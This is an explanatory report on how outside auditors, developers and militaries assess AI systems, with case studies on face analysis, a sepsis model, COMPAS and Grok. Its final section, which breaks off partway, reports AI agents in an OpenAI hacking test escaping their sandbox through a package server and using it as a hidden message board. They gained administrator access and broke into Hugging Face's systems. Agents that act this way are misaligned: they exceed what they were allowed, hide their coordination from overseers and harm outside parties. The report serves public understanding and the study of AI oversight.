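# Outside scrutiny of AI systems compared with the risk assessments of developers and militaries

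## Who are the insiders and the outsiders, and how could one tell which judge better?

Outside scrutiny of artificial intelligence is the assessment of AI systems by people who do not answer to the organisations that build, buy or operate them. Those organisations also assess their own systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models before release and publish risk reports, which are written arguments about how dangerous the models are. Armed forces run operational tests, in which a weapon's ordinary users try it out under realistic conditions, and their lawyers carry out weapons reviews to check that the state can lawfully use a new weapon. The outside assessors are more varied and include university researchers, parliamentary auditors, newspapers, human rights groups, government institutes and, occasionally, an allied country.

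*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal written by people from more than two dozen organisations, points out that third parties examine consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than they examine AI systems. How much that matters depends on how well insiders judge on their own. They know the system best, but they also have the most to lose from bad news about it.

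### Who counts as what

An insider builds, buys or operates a system, or answers to someone who does. An outsider assesses the system and answers to none of these people. Auditors classify assessments by their distance from the maker. In a first-party assessment the maker examines its own product, in a second-party assessment the maker hires someone to do it, and in a third-party assessment someone independent of the maker does it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on the place of civil society in European AI auditing, makes the same distinctions, treating consulting firms on contract as second parties and defining a third party as one that has no contract with the developer.

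Many writers draw the lines between first, second and third parties differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the international standards bodies, counts a consultant whom the maker controls as part of the first party. Its second party is anyone with a "user interest" in the product, including purchasers, government procurement bodies, consumer groups and even regulators. *Learn the Basics*, an archived page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts government in a separate fourth category. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts another team in the same company as a second party, while *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats the work of outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

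In *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) count a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as third-party. Under the definitions above it is second-party, because Facebook hired the non-profit that made it. They add that work by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as auditing, though they credit these groups with some of the most striking findings of harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) does count such work, provided the audited organisation has not hired the people doing it. So a company that announces a third-party audit may have commissioned it, and a reader has to ask who chose the assessor, who paid, and who decided what to publish.

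| Assessor | Answers to | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | The developer's management | Insider, first party |
| Military programme office | The ministry that is buying the weapon | Insider, as buyer |
| Hired tester | The developer, under contract | Insider, second party |
| Government AI institute | A minister | Outsider to companies, third party |
| Parliamentary auditor | The legislature | Outsider, third party |
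| Allied state | Its own government | Outsider, third party, unless it buys or helps build the same system |
| Academic | A university and its funders | Outsider, third party, unless the maker commissions the work |
| Journalist | An editor | Outsider, third party |
| Human rights group | Its board and donors | Outsider, third party |

The military programme office, the staff who manage the purchase of a weapon, fits poorly on the three-party scale. ISO/IEC would call it a second party, because it orders the weapon and a contractor usually builds it. But it is still an insider, because its task is to get the weapon delivered and a serious fault in the weapon is a fault in its own project.

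Four organizations do much of the outside assessing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, tests leading models before and after release. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress.

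CAISI recently became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its official NIST page, though the older name is still more familiar. The new name is in keeping with a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

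Some bodies fall between insiders and outsiders. A test office inside a defence ministry may depend on the ministry for its staff and still report to parliament, as the Pentagon's does to Congress. The status of government AI institutes depends on whose system they are testing. The AI Security Institute is an outsider when it tests an American company's chatbot, but if it tested a targeting system for the British army, one arm of a government would be checking another. CAISI's position is further complicated because, besides evaluating models, it is also meant to act as industry's main point of contact in government and to help secure American dominance of international standards.

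Independence depends on more than funding. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies, and the AI Security Institute is among its funders. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set a demanding standard. Evaluators must be free to judge and publish, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to keep going from one year to the next. By this standard, credits that a provider can withdraw give an evaluator only partial control. Taking part in a test does not amount to control over it. In a joint exercise of several national institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of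 Kenya running a model itself.

### See, recognise, report

Two competent assessors can examine one system and come away with different lists of dangers. To bring a danger to light, an assessor has to come across the evidence, understand that it points to something dangerous, and then tell someone beyond the project who could act on it or warn others. The chance of success is a product:

chance of finding and reporting a danger = chance of seeing it × chance of recognising it once seen × chance of reporting it once recognised

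Each factor is conditional on the step before, so the factors can be multiplied directly. One low factor can make the product low even when two others are high.

Insiders can see more of an AI system than outsiders can. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, meaning they could put questions to a model and read its answers. White-box access, which also opens up the model's internal workings, remained very limited. So did "gray-box" access, which falls in between and might let an evaluator read a model's intermediate reasoning. A company may also use a model only in-house, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and testing the public product will not reveal dangers specific to either. Red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, has the same limit. Embedded assessment,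 in which outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's, is meant to close this gap.

But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in their own products, especially when customers use them in ways nobody considered during development. A local reporter may well find such a flaw before any engineer does.

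It is harder to say whether insiders or outsiders are better at recognizing risks. Brundage and colleagues draw on psychological research into groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. Raji and colleagues describe a narrower problem, which is that internal auditors base their idea of harm on legal requirements and on principles the company itself has chosen. Makers of policing software, for example, attend to what police officers need from it, while the people the police watch may have other expectations. Outsiders have blind spots too. NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit raised the matter. Lack of access doesn't explain the omission, because NIST had the software throughout.

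Insiders are in their weakest position when they report what they find. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. A hired tester is freer than an employee, but not by much if the client controls publication.

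Outsiders risk less, though their reports also fail to reach the right people. Researchers who test a model may lose access to it or face legal threats, so many want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Others do not know where to send their findings. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only three allowed anonymous reports.

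CAISI shows how an outside assessor can lose this last link while keeping the others. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the president's staff. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on the ABC News site, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), though its website still lists an assessment of a Chinese model that came out in June. A Spanish text of the same story, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, adds that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped,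 and that the centre's annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. GAO has better protection. Congress gives it topics but doesn't tell it what to find, its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end that term early.

Some numbers make the trade-off easier to see. They are invented, and no measurement lies behind any of them.

| Assessor | See | Recognise | Report | Product |
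|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Outsider with black-box access | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Embedded outsider | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Out of 100 dangers, this insider comes across 90, recognises 54 and reports about 22. The black-box outsider reports nearly everything it recognises, but it comes across only 30 dangers and reports 16. The embedded outsider comes across somewhat fewer dangers than the insider but gets about 44 reported, twice as many. If the insider and the embedded outsider both search, the chance that both fail to report a given danger is 0.78 × 0.56, or about 0.44, so together they report about 56 of the 100. This assumes that their findings are independent, meaning that a danger reported by one is no more likely than any other to be reported by the other. If the embedded outsider reports everything the insider does, the pair reports only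 the embedded outsider's 44.

The ranking is sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If the black-box outsider's chance of seeing a fault rises from 0.3 to 0.4, it draws level with the insider. If the insider reports as freely as an outsider, at 0.9, its score rises to 0.49, the highest of all. On these numbers, the weakness of self-assessment lies almost entirely in reporting, and an organisation could in principle fix it without admitting outsiders. The cases at Google and Facebook give reason to doubt that many would. The averages also hide a good deal of variation between dangers. For example, a black-box outsider has no chance of seeing a fault in a model that never leaves the company.

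### Three yardsticks

The number of real dangers an assessor finds is a poor test of its judgment on its own, because an assessor who condemned every system would never miss one. This holds even if the count allows for how serious the dangers are and whether the assessor found them before they hurt anyone.

A comparison of how many dangers each group finds also has to count false alarms, which are reported dangers that turn out not to exist or to be much smaller. Suppose one group issues 20 warnings of which 18 are sound, and another issues 60 of which 30 are sound. The second group has found more real dangers, but half of its warnings led to wasted investigations. Which group did better depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a wasted investigation, and that differs greatly between a rude chatbot and a missile battery that misidentifies an airliner. Each side also has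 a reason to favor one kind of result, since a campaigning group can gain attention from an alarming one and a company gains time from a reassuring one.

False alarms are hard to count because acting on a warning tends to remove the evidence that it was right. If a developer repairs a fault the day after an outsider points it out, the harm never happens, and a sceptic can say that it never would have. Warnings about rare catastrophes are also hard to judge, because five years without one is little evidence against a danger that might occur once in fifty years.

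The remaining measure is whether the findings changed anything. Raji and colleagues list voluntary moratoriums, lawsuits, congressional hearings, and product recalls or redesigns among the results of outside findings, and Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. A company can also ignore an audit or turn it into advertising. Clearview AI, a face recognition firm, boasted of perfect accuracy "across all demographic groups" using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action over how it had collected its photos of faces.

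Whether a warning leads to change depends as much on the power of whoever gives it as on their judgement. GAO's findings go to the legislature that sets an agency's budget, while a human rights group with an equally good report may get only a polite letter. Insiders could be far ahead of everyone by this measure, because an engineer who spots a fault can sometimes fix it the same afternoon, without a report and without anyone outside hearing of it. Change is also only worth having if the warning was right, since a ministry that scraps a sound system after a false alarm is worse off.

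### Estimating the dangers nobody found

One would have to know how many dangers a system has to say that insiders found most of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. Software engineers adapted the method to inspecting programs. Two reviewers search the same code separately, and the engineers use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults both missed.

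Applied to an AI system it would go like this, again with invented figures. Insiders find 40 dangers. Outsiders, searching separately, find 25, and 10 dangers appear on both lists. The outsiders' 25 serve as a sample of all the dangers there are. Insiders had found 10 of those 25, or 40 per cent, so presumably they found about 40 per cent of the whole. If 40 dangers make up 40 per cent of the total, the total is 100:

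estimated total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Between them, the two sides have found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different dangers out of an estimated 100, which leaves about 45 unfound. One can also use the overlap to compare the two sides without knowing the true total in advance. Insiders found 10 of the outsiders' 25 dangers, so they caught about 40 per cent of everything, while outsiders found 10 of the insiders' 40, or about 25 per cent. With lists this short the estimate is loose, and chance alone would allow a total anywhere from about 70 to about 170.

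The method also works only if the two searches are independent, and they seldom are, because some dangers are easier to spot than others. Suppose the real total is 200. Twenty dangers are obvious, and both sides find them all. Of the other 180, insiders find 20 and outsiders find 5, with none in common. The lists hold 40 and 25 entries as before, but the overlap is now 20, so the formula gives 40 × 25 / 20 = 50. Since the two lists together cover 45 dangers, an official reading that result would think five remained to be found, when the real number is 155.

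An outsider who first reads the company's risk report causes the same error, because people find again what they have read about. Embedded assessors run this risk more than most, since they use the same files as the staff and talk to them every day. Their access helps them see more, but it reduces the independence behind the figure of 0.56. Searches can also be too different from each other. If engineers study a model's internal workings while a human rights group interviews people affected by it, their lists may share only two entries, and the formula then gives a total of 500, which is probably far too many.

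False alarms also distort the result. If five of the outsiders' 25 dangers are not real, no accurate insider list will contain them, and the right calculation is 40 × 20 / 10 = 80. It is also hard to decide when two entries describe the same danger. Longpre and colleagues found reporting forms with 7 to 53 fields, which sorted flaws into categories that do not correspond to one another. Finally, the system must stay the same between the searches, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the product.

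The greatest obstacle is that the public usually sees only the outsiders' list. In a software inspection one manager holds both lists, but with AI the company or the ministry holds the insiders' list. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on frontier models as sparse and inconsistent. Developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and readers often cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since details about chemical or biological weapons risks could help an attacker, and armed forces have their own reasons to classify a weapon's weak points. But without the insiders' list, outsiders cannot count the overlap between the two.

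The public record is also biased because insiders' lists of dangers are mostly private. When outsiders publish a danger, the public cannot tell whether insiders had missed it, which would call for different people, or had known and kept quiet, which would call for different disclosure rules. Dangers that insiders found and removed before release leave no public trace, so the record overstates how many dangers outsiders find compared with insiders. It probably also understates how often insiders raise false alarms, because their groundless worries stay in internal memos while those of outsiders are published. Fair comparisons therefore have to come from the few occasions when both lists are available, such as a lawsuit, a leak, an accident inquiry with the power to demand documents, or an outside review of a company's own risk report, like METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of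 sabotage by its models.

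## Have outside tests of AI products found harms their makers had missed?

Makers' and outsiders' judgments are easier to compare when the maker has answered its critics in public. Makers have done so in disputes over face-analysis software, a hospital sepsis alarm, a score that courts use to predict reoffending, and images made by the chatbot Grok.

### Faces

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold software that guessed whether a face in a photograph was male or female. None of them documented its accuracy on a standard test. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three services on official portraits they collected of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale.

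Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, and a large disparity appeared only when Buolamwini and Gebru split the faces by both sex and skin type. IBM's system had the highest error rate for darker-skinned women, 34.7%, but misjudged only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%, from Face++.

To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa's portraits alone, which were as sharp as the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. The pattern held, and every South African portrait that Microsoft's system misclassified was of a darker-skinned woman.

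The companies may have missed the high error rates for darker-skinned women, or never looked for them. Two widely used collections of test faces were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a company relying on them could have missed the problem in good faith. But IBM's software also reported its confidence in each answer, and that confidence was lowest for darker-skinned women, a clue its engineers could have followed up. The testers were not entirely outside the industry, as Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper came out. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was the lowest of the three companies', but it was still 20.8%.

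In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies named in *Gender Shades* to see whether publicity had made a difference. Their study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), also added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
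| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent the companies their results, and the other two took about 190 days. This is good evidence, but not proof, that naming companies speeds up repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of faces they would be judged on and could have tuned their software to those faces.

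Amazon replied within a day. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud business, objected that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not said what confidence threshold they applied. Amazon had tested the latest version on 12,000 images from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

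Wood was right that thresholds matter. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, compared with the researchers' 17.0%, because it counted only the answers in which the software had at least 99% confidence. Both sides could be right about the version. The researchers ran their test in August 2018 and Amazon updated the product in November, but if the update fixed the problem, customers had been using the faulty version until then. Amazon's grouping by ethnicity is weaker evidence, because skin colour varies widely among African Americans and an average can hide errors on the darkest faces.

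Wood also argued that guessing a person's sex is a different technology from matching a face to an identity, which is what the police do. According to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, Buolamwini answered that a company should check every system it sells for analysing human faces. Later in 2019 NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Amazon did not take part. It had said that its cloud service could not be downloaded for such testing.

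*Gender Shades* does well on all three measures from the previous section: it found a real fault, its main finding held up, and the companies changed their products. The longer-term results are more mixed. After the racial justice protests of June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its product. In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers the feature that guesses a person's sex, and gave existing customers another year to use it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives the risk of stereotyping and discrimination as a reason, so lower error rates had not been enough to keep the feature available. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested five systems still in use and found all of them less accurate at judging the sex of women from the Global South than of women from the Global North. Researchers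 have since audited image generators in the same way, including models from Google and OpenAI in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

### Sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that kills many hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

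Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, the usual measure for such models, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and obtained an AUC of 0.63. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were correct.

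Part of Epic's response, reported by Healthcare IT News in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, was that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. That would reduce false alarms but miss more patients, and it cannot raise the AUC, which already takes every threshold into account. A stronger defence came from one of the study's own researchers, who said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the study used a clinical definition of the illness and when it began. The researcher thought billing codes too imprecise to matter to patients, which seems right, since a hospital wants to know who is getting sick now.

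The model's accuracy also varies by hospital. Published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. So 0.63 is a fair figure for Michigan but a poor guide to any particular hospital elsewhere. It is, however, close to the average of 0.65 across three outside studies covering more than 920,000 cases, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

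In November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan study, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own patients using the clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems.

| Tester | AUC, first version | AUC, second version |
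|---|---|---|
| Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | – |
| Three outside studies pooled | 0.65 | – |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time Epic's figures were accurate, or even conservative. But the new version still raises many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flags never develop sepsis. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was ready, because Epic advises against relying on the scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

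Outsiders were right about the first version, and Epic fixed what they had criticised, though it is unknown whether their criticism prompted the fix. Healthcare organisations have been slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, 95 used it and more than 100 still used the first. Most of the 2026 testers work for health systems that use the tool, so they are not complete outsiders, but they do not answer to Epic.

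Outside tests of Epic's model for predicting hospital readmissions roughly confirmed the company's own figure. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73, and the same meta-analysis found that outside tests averaged 0.70. Such confirmation is useful to hospitals but gets little news coverage.

### Reoffending

In the sepsis dispute one definition was clearly better suited to the purpose than the other. The argument over COMPAS, a questionnaire-based score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend, had no such way out. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters had obtained the scores through public records requests and then checked who faced new charges within two years. They had no access to the software itself. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black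 defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that it was fair. Both used the same data, in which a medium or high score counts as a flag:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
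| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the middle rows, which show that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a bad score. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a bad score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, so judges had no reason to interpret it differently by race.

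No imperfect score could have satisfied both standards when the groups reoffended at different rates. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and in each the score flags 60% of those who will reoffend and is right about 60% of the people it flags. If 50 people in group A will reoffend, the score flags 30 of them and 20 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 who will not reoffend. If 30 people in group B will reoffend, it flags 18 of them and 12 others, so it wrongly flags about 17% of the 70 who will not. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

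The general rule, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017, is

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

where p is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If v and t are the same for both groups and p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The only escapes are a score that is never wrong when it flags someone (v = 1) and one that catches nobody (t = 0). For Black defendants in Broward County the formula gives 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72, or about 44%, which matches ProPublica's figure apart from rounding.

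Whether ProPublica found a real danger or raised a false alarm therefore depends on values. Someone who cares most about people jailed for crimes they would never commit will side with ProPublica, and someone who wants a score to mean the same thing for everybody will side with Northpointe. The base rates are also open to question, because the data record new charges and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally closely. Northpointe had not treated unequal false positives as a harm, which is different from overlooking an arithmetic error, and it took an outsider to make that a public question.

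The practical results were small. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in July 2016 that judges could keep using COMPAS if the reports they receive carry warnings, including one that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders. Northpointe renamed itself Equivant in 2017 and kept selling COMPAS.

### Grok

In late December 2025 users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often posted such images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued over earlier research, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI. About 65% were sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million in all. In the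 sample, 101 appeared to show children in a sexualised way, which implies about 23,000 in all. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

Sampling error alone means the number of images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, which hardly changes the picture. The definition of "sexualised" matters more, because the campaign group included people in underwear or swimwear. The group also did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. Its total of three million images is therefore not a count of victims. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That is a much narrower category, so his statement and the group's count could both be true.

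The company first limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying users. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation. In tests that Reuters reported in early February, Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, even though the reporters had told it that the people shown did not consent.

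xAI had probably not missed anything here. It had launched a "spicy" mode for its image and video tool the previous August, and the pictures were appearing on a network that Musk also controlled, where any employee could have counted them. The outsiders contributed a number, which turned individual complaints into something a regulator could act on.

### What developers test for, and what outsiders test for

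These cases became known because outsiders succeeded in them, or at least started a lasting argument. Audits that come to nothing leave little trace, so the most famous findings are a poor guide to how well outsiders usually do. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that well-publicised audits have "occasionally" led companies to change their models.

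In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers had issued with new general-purpose models and 248 later sources, 211 of them wholly by third parties. They graded each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A 0 meant that the source reported no evaluation, a 1 that it mentioned one vaguely, a 2 that it gave a result but little about the method, and a 3 that it gave enough detail to make sense of the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64.

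That gap is much less impressive than it looks. The researchers found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects, and kept mainly peer-reviewed papers. A paper with nothing on bias would never have come up, whereas a developer's report with nothing on bias was included and scored 0. The grades also measure how fully a source describes its tests, not how good those tests are.

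Sensitive content gets the most attention in developers' own reports, which interviewees at the companies attributed to fear of embarrassment. Working conditions appear in only 8% of these reports. Reporting on environmental cost fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely with its latest release. Scores for bias recovered in the third quarter of 2025, but those for environmental cost did not. One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad.

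This failure differs from the one in *Gender Shades* because developers who once measured a harm and then stopped reporting it have not missed it. More skilled testers would not help much. Anyone who can use a model can test it for bias, unequal performance and sensitive content, but outsiders cannot work out from its answers how much electricity its training took or what the people who labelled its data were paid. Only the developer can provide that information, and one interviewee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

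Reuel and colleagues left out the tests that METR and the AI Security Institute run with developers' cooperation, because those tests cover other dangers, such as the misuse of biology. The study's averages therefore don't show who is better at finding the risks that frontier developers call catastrophic.

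## What have outside evaluators found at the leading AI companies?

The most detailed evidence on the risks that developers call catastrophic comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a language model that works through a task on its own, running programs and acting on the results. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each investigated the attack and published their findings, so, unusually, there are several accounts to compare.

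### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

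OpenAI's staff had several warnings. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and agents were soon using the server as a message board. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server in this way, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaw the agents had used, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board.

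OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Staff saw the evidence three times in six weeks, but either misjudged it or did not pass it to the people who could have connected the findings.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single compromised machine to administrator access on several clusters. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI system but could not tell whose. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without safeguards,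 and both guesses were wrong. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it was full of attack commands, so they used an open model on their own machines.

OpenAI took longer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July its monitoring flagged agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two and had found OpenAI's server name during its investigation. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Nine days had passed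 since the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers, and it had taken both companies' records to identify the attacker.

OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July and credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally. That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days before that alert.

### What were the agents after?

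The admission left a lot out, and within three days Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry were pressing for a fuller account. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and also gave access to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI and the outsiders published separate reports on 26 August.

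*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that the three investigators spent at OpenAI's offices over three visits, on terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. As usual for METR, they took no payment but accepted free access to the company's models, in this case worth about $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while deciding what to do. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

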